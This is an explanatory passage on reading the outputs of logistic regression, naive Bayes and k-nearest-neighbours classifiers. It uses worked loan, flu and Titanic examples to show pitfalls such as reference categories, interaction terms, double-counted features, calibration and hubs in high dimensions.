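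Suppose the bank adds loan purpose to the model, with cars as the reference category and weights of 0.2 for education and 0.6 for business. The odds ratio for business is e^0.6 = 1.82 relative to cars, but e^(0.6 − 0.2) = 1.49 relative to education. If an analyst makes business the reference instead, cars get −0.6, education gets −0.4 and the intercept rises by 0.6. The sign for education flips, but every prediction stays the same. A reader who doesn't know the reference could conclude from the first version that education loans are risky and from the second that they are safe.

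The intercept also describes a reference case, which is often impossible. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* predicts diabetes among Pima (Native American) women from blood pressure and whether they have ever been pregnant. The intercept of −3.165 is the log-odds of diabetes for a woman who has never been pregnant and has a blood pressure of zero.

### Interaction terms

An interaction term multiplies two features together, so that the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose the bank finds that missed payments matter less among home owners and adds this term to the loan model:

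−0.6 × missed payments × home owner

A missed payment still adds 0.8 for someone who doesn't own a home, but only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for an owner. The odds ratios are 2.23 and 1.22. Raising e to the power of −0.6 gives 0.55, which is the owners' odds ratio divided by the non-owners', not the odds ratio for either group. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (2025) derives the same rule for a model whose weights can differ between clusters of cases.

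Someone who reads only the main weight of 0.8 would greatly overstate the effect of missed payments for owners. The −0.5 for owning a home now applies only to people with no missed payments. For someone with two missed payments, owning a home changes the log-odds by −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7. If the bank had multiplied missed payments by income instead, the main weight on missed payments would apply only to someone with no income.

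### Large weights and large contributions

Guidotti and colleagues use weights to describe the whole model and contributions to describe one case. Weights and contributions can rank features differently. In Molnar's cancer model, the largest weight is 0.82, for each sexually transmitted disease a woman has had. If a woman has had none but has an intrauterine device, the disease feature contributes nothing and the device adds 0.62.

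A small weight can also produce a large contribution. In the Pima model, the weight is 0.04 per unit of blood pressure, against −0.468 for a past pregnancy, but a blood pressure of 80 contributes 3.2.

That comparison is a little unfair, since 3.2 is the difference from a woman with a blood pressure of zero. Compared with a woman at 70, the contribution is 0.4, slightly less than the effect of a past pregnancy. The loan applicant's income contribution also needs a realistic baseline. If the average applicant earns €35,000, the average contribution is −1.4, so this applicant's −1.2 makes the risk higher than average, even though the negative sign seems to count in the applicant's favour. The bank could reasonably give income as a reason for the refusal.

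Rousseeuw avoids this by subtracting the average from each contribution. The first applicant in the German data is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short-term loan to buy a television. All her contributions are above average except the one for the high interest rate, and her predicted chance of success is over 90 per cent.

### When exactly one of two conditions holds

Careful reading avoids all of these mistakes, but it can't help when the formula is unable to represent the pattern in the data. Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan forms contain an error. Each form has a box to tick for joint applications and a space for a second applicant's name. A form is wrong if the applicant has done exactly one of the two. The bank trains a logistic regression on 400 forms, 100 for each combination:

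| Box ticked | Second name | Wrong forms | Predicted probability | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 of 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Yes | No | 100 of 100 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| No | Yes | 100 of 100 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 of 100 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Training starts with all weights at zero, so every form gets a probability of 0.5. Among the forms with a tick, 100 have a prediction error of +0.5 and 100 have an error of −0.5. These cancel out, so the weight for the box stays at zero. The same is true of the weight for the name and the intercept, so the starting weights are already the best fit. In real data the four groups would differ slightly in size, so the weights would be close to zero rather than exactly zero.

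No other weights could classify all four groups correctly. With intercept b and weights w₁ and w₂, the log-odds would have to satisfy:

- b < 0 and b + w₁ + w₂ < 0 for the correct forms
- b + w₁ > 0 and b + w₂ > 0 for the wrong ones

Adding the first pair gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, and adding the second gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, a contradiction. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) has a similar proof for a linear formula that must output exactly 0 or 1. Both weights would have to be 1, so a form with both features would get 2 instead of 0.

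The zero weights mean that the model does not use the box or the name. But the two features together determine whether a form is wrong, and the model does not capture that relationship.

The weights are near zero only because the groups are balanced. If just one form in ten has a second name, among ticked and unticked forms alike, the box gets a weight of 4.4 and the name still gets zero. This model is right about 90 per cent of forms but wrong about every form with a second name.

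More flexible models can learn such patterns. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made 40,000 small images that each contained two shapes, each lighter or darker than the background. The class depended on whether one shape was lighter and the other darker, and the four combinations were equally common. Neural networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the test images correctly.

Looking at features one by one before training doesn't help. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) notes that in the many-feature version of this problem, models that use only some of the relevant features can't separate the classes at all.

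Something similar may occur in genetics. Batista, Madar and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction models matter*, used linear regression with an interaction term to search for pairs of gene locations linked to body mass in rats and mice. An "exactly one of two" term found many more pairs than the usual product term in both species, and accounted for almost all the significant pairs in mice. These statistical associations still need biological confirmation. But Batista and colleagues also prove that there's no good reason for the common shortcut of looking for interactions only among locations that have an effect on their own.

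A logistic regression can represent the pattern if the analyst adds the product of the two features. With an intercept of −3, weights of 6 for the box and the name, and −12 for their product, the log-odds are −3 for correct forms and +3 for wrong ones, which give probabilities of 5 and 95 per cent. Here too, the main weights are misleading when read alone, because a tick adds 6 only when there is no second name.

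### Residual and calibration plots

A single residual (the prediction error for one case) is hard to interpret in a logistic regression because the label is always 0 or 1. *Logistic Regression* recommends smoothing the residuals, which amounts to averaging them over similar cases. If borrowers with low and high incomes both defaulted more often than those in the middle, a model with a straight-line effect of income would miss this pattern, and the average residual would be positive at both ends of the income range and negative in the middle.

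The same plot shows no problem for the loan forms. The average residual is zero with or without a tick, and with or without a second name. The problem appears only when the analyst groups the forms by both features at once, as in the last column of the table, where the averages are half a point away from zero.

An ordinary calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, does not show the error either. The model gives every form a probability of 0.5 and half the forms are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Separate calibration plots for the four combinations would show the failure, because the observed frequency in each is 0 or 1 while the predicted probability is 0.5.

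An analyst who doesn't know which features to combine can start with the deviance, a measure of misfit that is zero for a perfect model. For the 400 forms it is 554.5, the same as for a model with no features. This is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the features are useless or the formula is wrong. Adding the product term, with the weights given above, lowers the deviance to 39, which shows that the formula was wrong. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, and some will seem to help by chance, so the analyst should test any promising product on new data.

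## Reading a naive Bayes classifier as a sum of evidence

To read a naive Bayes classifier, start with the log prior odds and add each feature's log likelihood ratio:

log-odds = log(prior odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

This sum comes from writing Bayes' rule once for each class and dividing the equation for class 1 by the equation for class 0. The shared denominator, P(features), cancels, and the independence assumption splits P(features | class 1) / P(features | class 0) into one likelihood ratio per feature.

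Suppose 20 per cent of a clinic's patients have flu, so the prior odds are 0.25 and their logarithm is −1.39. The clinic has counted three symptoms in its records:

| | With flu | Without flu | LR if present | LR if absent | Log LR if present | Log LR if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| Cough | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 | +0.69 | −0.56 |
| Aches | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 | +2.30 | −0.64 |

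A patient with all three symptoms has odds of 0.25 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 20, which is a probability of 20/21, or 95 per cent. The natural logarithms of the four factors sum to about 3.0.

Aches are stronger evidence of flu than fever is, even though half of flu patients don't have them, because they are so rare in everyone else. Someone who looked only at the first column would miss this and pick fever as the most telling symptom. Fever is the most useful symptom for ruling flu out, because its absence divides the odds by 4, while the absence of aches divides them by less than 2.

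An absent symptom also differs from an unknown one, which adds nothing to the sum. If the clinic has recorded a fever and asked about nothing else, the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the probability is 50 per cent. If it has also ruled out cough and aches, the odds fall to 0.30 and the probability to 23 per cent. Software that stores a blank as "no" will therefore underestimate the risk.

### The same formula as logistic regression

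For yes-or-no features, this sum is a linear formula. Going from "absent" to "present" changes a feature's contribution by a fixed amount, and that amount is its weight. The contributions of the absent values go into the intercept. For the flu model this gives:

log-odds = −3.97 + 2.77 × fever + 1.25 × cough + 2.94 × aches

*Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (Peot, 1996) credits the result to Marvin Minsky (1961) and extends it to features with several values, such as colour, by giving each value its own yes-or-no column.

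The weight of 2.77 for fever corresponds to an odds ratio of 16, although fever's likelihood ratio is 4. The odds ratio compares a patient with fever to one without, while the likelihood ratio compares a patient with fever to one whose temperature is unknown.

Naive Bayes counts each feature separately, so the first three weights stay the same if the clinic adds a fourth symptom. Separate counting makes the model easy to audit, because anyone with the records can check the 80 per cent by counting the flu patients with a fever. It also means training doesn't adjust for overlap between symptoms.

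Naive Bayes can't learn to recognise the loan forms that are wrong when exactly one of two conditions holds, because its formula is linear. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) tested a pattern of this kind with six irrelevant features added. Naive Bayes got 46 per cent right, which is no better than guessing. When they merged the two relevant features into one feature with four values, naive Bayes got everything right. A linear formula can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no features, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 for four.

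Counting can also fail where a linear formula would work. Domingos and Pazzani consider the rule "at least 8 of these 25 features are present". Even when trained on every possible case, naive Bayes wrongly accepts cases with six or seven of the features. The weights are all equal, as they should be, but the intercept is wrong, and adding a suitable constant fixes it.

### Where zero lies

In naive Bayes, a contribution of zero means that the value is equally common in both classes. Some software instead reports Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features using a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, show that for a two-class naive Bayes model, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution in the training population.

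Most of the clinic's patients have no fever, so fever's average contribution is −0.50. A patient with fever gets a Shapley value for fever of 1.39 + 0.50 = 1.89. Every patient's contribution shifts by the same amount, so the differences between patients stay the same. A chart of Shapley values for a naive Bayes model contains the same evidence as the table, measured from the average contribution instead of from zero, so a reader who has the table doesn't need the chart.

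### Nomograms

A nomogram is a chart for doing a calculation by reading positions off rulers. Doctors already used nomograms of logistic regressions to predict the outcomes of cancer treatment when *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, by Možina, Demšar and colleagues, adapted them for naive Bayes. Each feature gets a horizontal line, with its values marked at their log likelihood ratios. To make the numbers easier to add, the largest becomes 100 points and the rest scale with it. The reader adds up the points for one case and finds the matching probability on a scale at the bottom.

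Their example is the Titanic, where 711 of 2,201 people survived. In first class 203 people survived and 122 died, so the odds were 1.67, against 0.48 for everyone on board. The value for first class is the logarithm of 1.67/0.48, which is 1.25. The values are scaled so that the largest, 1.74 for being a woman, gets 100 points, which gives first class about 70 and being a child slightly less than 50. A child in first class therefore has about 120 points, which corresponds to a survival probability of about 80 per cent.

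The length of a feature's line shows how much that feature can change the result. Before reading the direction, one has to check which class the chart is for. Orange's *Nomogram*, from the data-mining program's documentation, uses the Titanic data to predict who did not survive, so every sign is the reverse of what it would be in a chart for survival.

Možina and colleagues also draw a confidence interval around each value. By their formula, the 95 per cent interval is 1.25 ± 0.21 for first class and 0.83 ± 0.37 for children, of whom there were only 109. These intervals include the uncertainty from counting a limited number of people but not the error from adding up overlapping features, so a narrow interval around the final probability can be misleading.

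*Predicting Regional Classification of Levantine Ivory Sculptures* (2008) uses such a chart to attribute carvings to a region. If a figure has double-lined eyes and its nostrils are excised rather than drilled, the probability that it is North Syrian exceeds 95 per cent. But the two details may not be separate evidence. If some North Syrian workshops habitually used both techniques and others used neither, the second detail adds less evidence than the chart shows.

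### Sufficient reasons

The sum also shows which symptoms were enough for the decision. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the flu model gives these results:

| Symptoms present | Odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 95% | Flu |
| Fever and aches | 5.71 | 85% | Flu |
| Cough and aches | 1.25 | 56% | Flu |
| Fever and cough | 1.05 | 51% | Flu |
| Aches only | 0.36 | 26% | No flu |
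| Fever only | 0.30 | 23% | No flu |
| Cough only | 0.07 | 6% | No flu |
| None | 0.02 | 2% | No flu |

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the model's decision whatever the other features are. Usually, no member of the set may be superfluous. For the patient with all three symptoms, any two of them are a sufficient reason, because the decision is still flu if the third is absent, but no single symptom is enough. For the patient with only a fever, the decision is not flu, and the only sufficient reason is the absence of both cough and aches.

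These reasons depend on the threshold. At 80 per cent, fever and aches would be the only sufficient reason for the first patient.

With three symptoms one can check every combination, but 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, found a fast method that works for any linear classifier:

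1. For each feature, calculate how far the log-odds would fall if its value changed to the one least favourable to the decision. For the patient with all three symptoms, the gaps are 2.94 for aches, 2.77 for fever and 1.25 for cough.
2. Calculate the log-odds with every feature at its least favourable value. Here that is a patient with no symptoms, at −3.97.
3. Restore the patient's real values one at a time, starting with the largest gap, until the log-odds pass the threshold. Restoring aches gives −1.03, and restoring fever as well gives +1.74. The reason is aches and fever.

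No sufficient reason is smaller than the one the method finds. If a smallest reason leaves out the feature with the largest gap, swapping that feature in for any member of the set can't lower the total, so the new set is a sufficient reason of the same size. Repeating the swap leads to the set that the method finds. The method runs in log-linear time because its slowest step is sorting the gaps, which takes time proportional to n log n for n features.

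A numerical feature needs a stated range because its least favourable value is at one end of that range. In the loan model, the gap for income would depend on whether the analyst sets the minimum income at €10,000 or at zero.

The same idea can list every sufficient reason. A search goes through the features in order of their gaps, tries both including and omitting each one, and abandons a branch as soon as the remaining gaps are too small to reach the threshold. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran it on 94,174 cases from 37 datasets, stopping at a million reasons per case. It took 0.23 seconds on average and found about 29,000 reasons per case.

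Nobody can read 29,000 reasons, so people will see one, probably the shortest. That reason is correct but can mislead. In the flu example, the method returns aches and fever, which might suggest that the cough didn't matter, but cough appears in two of the three sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues suggest instead counting how often each feature appears in the full list. They used these counts to check a popular post-hoc method, Anchor, on two datasets. In over 2,000 cases, Anchor's explanation included none of the most frequent features.

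### Zero counts

Sometimes a single value is a sufficient reason only because the training data were limited. Suppose the clinic's records cover 100 patients with flu, none of whom had a rash, and 400 without flu, 10 of whom did. The likelihood ratio for a rash is 0/0.025 = 0. The classifier then assigns zero probability of flu to any patient with a rash, even one with fever, cough and aches.

Smoothing removes the zero, but someone has to choose how much to smooth. The usual formula is:

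P(value | class) = (count of the value in the class + α) / (size of the class + α × number of possible values)

The *Naive Bayes* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, calls smoothing with α = 1 Laplace smoothing and smoothing with any smaller α Lidstone smoothing. With α = 1, the two probabilities for a rash are 1/102 and 11/402, so the likelihood ratio is 0.36. If the other table entries stay the same, the patient with all four symptoms has odds of 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 and a probability of 88 per cent.

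In their main experiments, Domingos and Pazzani set α to one divided by the number of training cases. For this clinic that is 1/500, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.0008 and a probability of under 2 per cent. The same records support either decision, depending on the value of α, which readers of the table may never see. An extreme likelihood ratio is therefore a good reason to ask for the counts behind it.

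### Counting the same fever twice

Overlapping features cause a more serious error, because collecting more records does not remove it. The patient who has a fever but no cough or aches has a flu probability of 23 per cent. If the clinic's software stores the fever in two columns, one filled in by the nurse and one by the thermometer, and the two always agree, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 twice instead of once. The odds rise from 0.30 to 1.20 and the probability to 55 per cent, so the decision changes from no flu to flu, although the second column adds no new information about the patient.

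Every entry in the table is still correct. Each fever column is positive for 80 per cent of flu patients and 20 per cent of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. The model's mistake is to multiply the two ratios to get 16. Because the columns always agree, both are positive for the same 80 per cent of flu patients and the same 20 per cent of the others, so their combined ratio is still 4.

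The absence of fever also counts twice. The probability for a patient with cough and aches but no fever drops from 56 to 24 per cent, which changes the decision in the other direction. Further copies increase the error. With three fever columns the first patient's probability would be 83 per cent, and with four it would be 95 per cent.

*BayesPath* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing tissue from microscope slides, tests this on real images. The researchers copied one observation 16 times and counted how many of the final answers changed. Ideally none would. With naive Bayes, 59 per cent of the answers changed on one collection of slides, and 31 and 49 per cent on two others. With BayesPath's own method, which accounts for the reliability of observations, between 6 and 9 per cent changed. Sixteen exact copies are an extreme test, but overlapping images of the same tissue also repeat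 evidence, to a lesser degree.

### Why the class is often right anyway

The second fever column adds 1.39 to the log-odds of everyone with a fever, so it can change the diagnosis only for feverish patients whose correct odds were between 0.25 and 1. The probability for the patient with all three symptoms rises from 95 to 99 per cent, which leaves the diagnosis the same.

Domingos and Pazzani work this out for two equally common classes and three features, one of which is an exact copy of another. Let p be the probability of the positive class given the copied feature alone, and q the probability given the other feature alone. The correct rule is to answer "positive" when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes does so when

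q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 0.6, the correct cut-off for q is 0.40 and the naive Bayes cut-off is 0.31. The two rules disagree only when q is between these values, where the copied feature weakly favours the positive class and the other feature opposes it slightly more strongly. Over all possible values of p and q, the rules disagree in about a tenth of the area.

Naive Bayes can choose the right class even when its probability estimate is badly wrong. In another of their examples, the true probability of the positive class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99. "Positive" is still the better answer, because both numbers are above 0.5.

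Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes chooses the best class in half of the space of possible true and estimated probabilities, but a coin toss would do as well. Their results on 28 datasets are more convincing. Naive Bayes was often more accurate than more flexible methods, even where the features clearly overlapped. The average overlap between pairs of features explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in its accuracy relative to each of those methods.

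This defence applies when both kinds of error are equally bad. If false positives are worse and the threshold has been raised to 0.8 to avoid them, the case with a true probability of 0.51 should get a "no", but naive Bayes gives it a confident "yes".

### Extreme probabilities and how to correct them

Overconfidence grows with the number of overlapping features, so it is worst for long documents. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, found that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as a text gets longer, because naive Bayes treats every additional word as new information. But the later words in an article about football mostly repeat the evidence that it is about football. If each word added 0.05 to the log-odds on average, a text of 20 words would get a probability of 73 per cent and one of 200 words would get 99.995 per cent.

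On the tissue slides, the confidence of naive Bayes differed from its accuracy by an average of 33 to 67 percentage points, depending on the task. scikit-learn's *Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers* uses artificial data with two informative features and two that are mixtures of them. Naive Bayes is overconfident on these data, but according to the guide, its results can vary widely when the data are generated again with a different random seed.

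Several methods correct the probabilities after training. *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* reports a significant improvement from binning, which sorts cases into groups by their predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its group. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* tests two kinds of correction curve: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls. Isotonic regression can overfit small datasets. The logistic curve has a different problem, as Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, show: the scores of naive Bayes are often so skewed that the correction makes the probabilities worse. They propose a more flexible curve:

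corrected log-odds = a × log(p) + b × log(1 − p) + c

With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, this leaves p unchanged. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, it halves the log-odds, which would be the right correction if every feature appeared twice. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* applied such a curve to naive Bayes, fitting it on training cases only and testing it on others.

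However, no rising curve can repair the flu model with two fever columns, because a rising curve keeps patients in the same order and the model's order is wrong. The model gives 55 per cent to the patient with only a fever, who should have 23, and 24 per cent to the patient with cough and aches, who should have 56. A correction curve can make the probabilities right on average across all patients with the same score, but the error for an individual patient depends on which features the model counted twice. The better repair is to delete one of the fever columns or give each a weight of one half.

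### Finding double counting

A simple check is to look for pairs of features whose percentages nearly match in both classes. Unrelated symptoms can also be equally common, so the next step is to count how often the two features occur together within each class. If the two fever columns were independent within each class, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of flu patients would be positive on both, but the records show 80 per cent. Among patients without flu, the expected figure is 4 per cent and the actual figure is 20 per cent.

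For many features, a program can do this for every pair. Domingos and Pazzani use the measure

D(A, B | class) = H(A | class) + H(B | class) − H(A and B | class)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a feature once the class is known. D is zero if the features are independent within each class. With the usual definition of entropy, the two fever columns score 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was about either of them. Checking pairs can miss overlap that involves three or more features at once.

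A high overlap score doesn't prove that the classifier's decisions are worse. On a dataset of chess endgames, Domingos and Pazzani tried every way of merging two features into one. The overlap between the two features explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new cases, while accuracy on held-out training cases explained about half. In an artificial example, merging the two features that overlapped most lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 90.1 per cent, while merging the two that overlapped least raised it to 96.9 per cent. So someone who cares only about the decisions should try removing or merging features and measure accuracy on held-out cases. Someone who uses the probabilities should also draw a calibration plot, and be suspicious if far fewer than 99 per cent of the cases given a 99 per cent probability turn out positive.

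Another check is to train a logistic regression on the same data and compare the nomograms, because jointly fitted weights can compensate for overlap between features. Možina and colleagues did this for the Titanic data, after shifting each line of the naive Bayes nomogram so that its lowest value was zero. The two nomograms looked almost the same except for the position of the crew. Crew members were all adults and nearly all men, so naive Bayes had partly counted their age and sex a second time when it counted their crew status.

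## Reading a k-nearest-neighbours decision from its votes

Reading a k-NN decision starts with the k stored cases that voted, their labels and their distances from the new case. Suppose a bank uses k = 1 and has two past borrowers on file. Case A was 41, earned €32,000 and repaid the loan. Case B was 65, earned €30,500 and defaulted. The new applicant is 40 and earns €30,000.

| | Distance to A (repaid) | Distance to B (defaulted) | Decision |
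|---|---|---|---|
| Income in euros | √(1² + 2,000²) ≈ 2,000 | √(25² + 500²) ≈ 501 | Refuse |
| Income in thousands of euros | √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 | √(25² + 0.5²) ≈ 25 | Lend |

The unit used for income determines how large an income difference counts as much as one year of age. With income in euros, a year counts as much as €1, and with income in thousands of euros, it counts as much as €1,000. The decision flips when a year counts as much as about €78. Unless someone sets this rate deliberately, the choice of units sets it by default.

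The neighbours' records don't show this rate. If the bank shows B's record to the applicant, the applicant can see that the incomes match and the ages don't, but not why the difference in age counted for so little.

The whole model also has no summary shorter than its stored cases, so someone who has studied a hundred of its decisions still has to look up the neighbours to predict the next one.

### Distance, scaling, k and ties

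Standardising the features, as with logistic weights, removes the arbitrary units. If the standard deviations are 12 years and €20,000, a year of age counts as much as €1,667 of income, and A is much nearer than B (0.13 against 2.08). But standardising is also a choice to treat a typical difference in one feature as equal to a typical difference in any other, even if one has nothing to do with repayment. If the bank recorded shoe size, logistic regression would probably give it a weight near zero, whereas in k-NN it would count as much as income. A few millionaires on file would also raise the standard deviation of income and make everyone else's incomes look alike.

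Even when the units are settled, the distance formula can change which borrowers are nearest. Manhattan distance adds up the differences without squaring them. Suppose one past borrower differs from the applicant by 3 years and €3,000, and another differs only by 5 years. With income in thousands, the first is nearer by Euclidean distance (4.2 against 5), but the second is nearer by Manhattan distance (5 against 6), because squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones. Cosine distance, which is common for texts, compares only the proportions between features, so an 80-year-old earning €60,000 would count as identical to the applicant.

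To see the effect of k, add four more borrowers to the bank's file:

| Case | Age | Income | Outcome | Distance, income in thousands | Distance, income in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | €32,000 | Repaid | 2.2 | 2,000 |
| C | 43 | €31,000 | Defaulted | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| D | 38 | €27,000 | Defaulted | 3.6 | 3,000 |
| E | 44 | €32,000 | Repaid | 4.5 | 2,000 |
| F | 36 | €33,000 | Repaid | 5.0 | 3,000 |
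| B | 65 | €30,500 | Defaulted | 25.0 | 501 |

The bank lends at k = 1 and k = 5 but refuses at k = 3 when income is measured in thousands of euros, and refuses at all three when it is measured in euros. A small k makes the decision depend on one or two records that may be unusual, while a large k includes people who are less like the applicant. Analysts usually pick the k that predicts held-out cases best on average, but it can still be a poor choice for a particular applicant.

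Ties are common when the features are whole numbers or yes-or-no answers. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 11 different counts of mismatches, so dozens of cases in a file of 1,000 may be equally near. With two classes, an odd k prevents a split vote, but it doesn't settle which of the tied cases vote. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) decides such ties in favour of the positive class, by counting a case as positive if any permissible choice of the k nearest has a positive majority. If default is the positive class, a lender using this rule refuses every applicant whose result depends on the tie. With an even k, the rule can give absurd results. If the stored cases are the whole numbers, with odd ones positive and even ones negative, then at k = 2 every number counts as positive, including the stored even ones. A program might instead keep whichever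 tied case comes first in the file, but then sorting the file could change a decision.

Anyone with the stored cases can rerun the vote under other reasonable choices. If the decision changes, the neighbours are a weak justification for the original one.

### Why distances bunch together

Near and far cases are easy to tell apart with two features, but with many features the nearest case may be hardly more similar to the applicant than a random one. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues generated a million random points and measured the distances to them from 1,000 further points. With one feature, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest. This ratio was about a million times smaller with ten features, and with 20 it was only four.

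Distances between cases vary less, relative to their average, as features are added. This is because a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, and long sums vary little relative to their size. The total of 100 dice, for example, is much more predictable in percentage terms than the result of one die. For independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance between two random cases is 0.66 with three features and 4.1 with 100. The standard deviation hardly changes, at about 0.25 and 0.24, so it falls from 38 per cent of the average distance to 6 per cent.

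Beyer and colleagues prove a general version. Let d be the distance from a new case to a random stored one. If

variance of d / (mean of d)² → 0

as the number of features grows, then for any small margin ε, the probability that

distance to the farthest case ≤ (1 + ε) × distance to the nearest case

approaches 1. This is a result about relative differences. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* stresses that the absolute gap between nearest and farthest need not shrink to zero. It only fails to keep pace with the distance to the nearest point.

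The features don't have to be independent for this to happen. In one of the simulations every feature was correlated with every other, and the ratio fell almost exactly as it did for independent features. But when the researchers generated up to 100 features from only two underlying numbers, the distances behaved as if there were two features. Neighbours also stay meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the new case falls inside one, which is what people hope for in classification. A bank with 40 columns that mostly reflect income and age may therefore have less of a problem than one with 15 unrelated columns.

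Real data can fall in between. Beyer and colleagues also examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. At least half of the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one in 15 per cent of searches, and within three times the distance of the tenth nearest in half of searches.

When distances are bunched together, a little noise is also likely to change which points are nearest, so a small recording error could give an applicant different neighbours. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of such bunching in 300 dimensions, where most pairs of points are about 25 apart and no pair is closer than 20. A useful check is to compare the neighbours' distances with the median distance to all stored cases. If the neighbours are 9 away and the median is 10, calling them the most similar cases on file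 means little.

### Hubs

Another effect of many features is that the same few cases keep turning up as neighbours. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call them hubs. They counted how often each of 10,000 random points appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always five, because every point has five neighbours. With three features, the counts were spread fairly evenly around that average. With more features, a few points had very high counts. The researchers measured this by the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values:

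| Distribution of each feature | 3 features | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.121 | 1.541 | 5.445 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.118 | 2.055 | 19.210 |

The hubs are cases near the centre of the data. *GICDM* (2026), which proposes a correction for hubs, explains this with Pythagoras' theorem. With many features, two random cases usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. If typical cases have a squared distance of 100 from the centre, the squared distance between two of them is about 200. If another case has a squared distance of 80 from the centre, its squared distance from each typical case is only about 180, which gives it an advantage in almost every search. With few features, a central case is mainly near other central cases.

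Hubs also occur in real data, though less than the random points suggest. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the cases vary. A dataset with three features had a skewness of 0.09, a diabetes dataset with eight had 0.56, and film reviews described by 11,885 word counts had 8.8. Hubs are therefore a bigger problem for texts than for a short loan form. Standard methods of reducing the number of features didn't reduce hubs much until so few features remained that useful information was probably lost.

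A hub is harmful when its label doesn't match those of the cases it votes on. Mismatches are common even without hubs. In the diabetes dataset, 32 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours had a different label from the patient. Adding features didn't increase the total number of mismatches but tended to concentrate them on the hubs. One mislabelled hub can therefore affect many decisions, and a reader wouldn't notice this from a single decision. Other cases, called antihubs, never appear as neighbours. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which presents software for measuring and reducing the problem, notes that their information is lost. A reader can check for hubs by counting how often each neighbour in a decision also appears in other people's decisions.

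### Finding the features that decided

Five neighbours with 784 features each give a reader 3,920 numbers to compare, with no indication of which ones matter. Barceló and colleagues argue that such cases need explanations in terms of features. They trained a 1-NN classifier on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, of 784 black or white pixels each. The classifier correctly labelled one image a 4, and the image's nearest neighbour was another 4. Changing 13 pixels was enough to switch the label to 9. Those pixels lay where the two digits differ in shape, so this counterfactual shows what mattered much more clearly than the neighbour does.

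The loan example shows how to get a feature explanation from distances. Suppose A and B are the only cases on file, and income is in thousands. The bank lends if the applicant is nearer to A:

(age − 41)² + (income − 32)² < (age − 65)² + (income − 30.5)²

Multiplying this out cancels the squares of age and income and leaves

48 × age − 3 × income < 2,450.25

The left side is 1,830 for the applicant, so the bank lends. It would refuse the same person at 53. At 40, no income of zero or more would change the decision, so the applicant's age is a sufficient reason for it. If the bank had shown the applicant only A's record, it would not have revealed that its model decides almost entirely on age.

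With Euclidean distance, the boundary between any two stored cases is always flat like this one. A larger file produces a boundary with many flat pieces, and standard optimisation methods can search each piece. Manhattan distance produces bent boundaries, which are much harder to search. Barceló and colleagues work out which explanations a computer can find efficiently:

| | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance | Number of differing yes-or-no features |
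|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest counterfactual | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason, k = 1 | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Hard |

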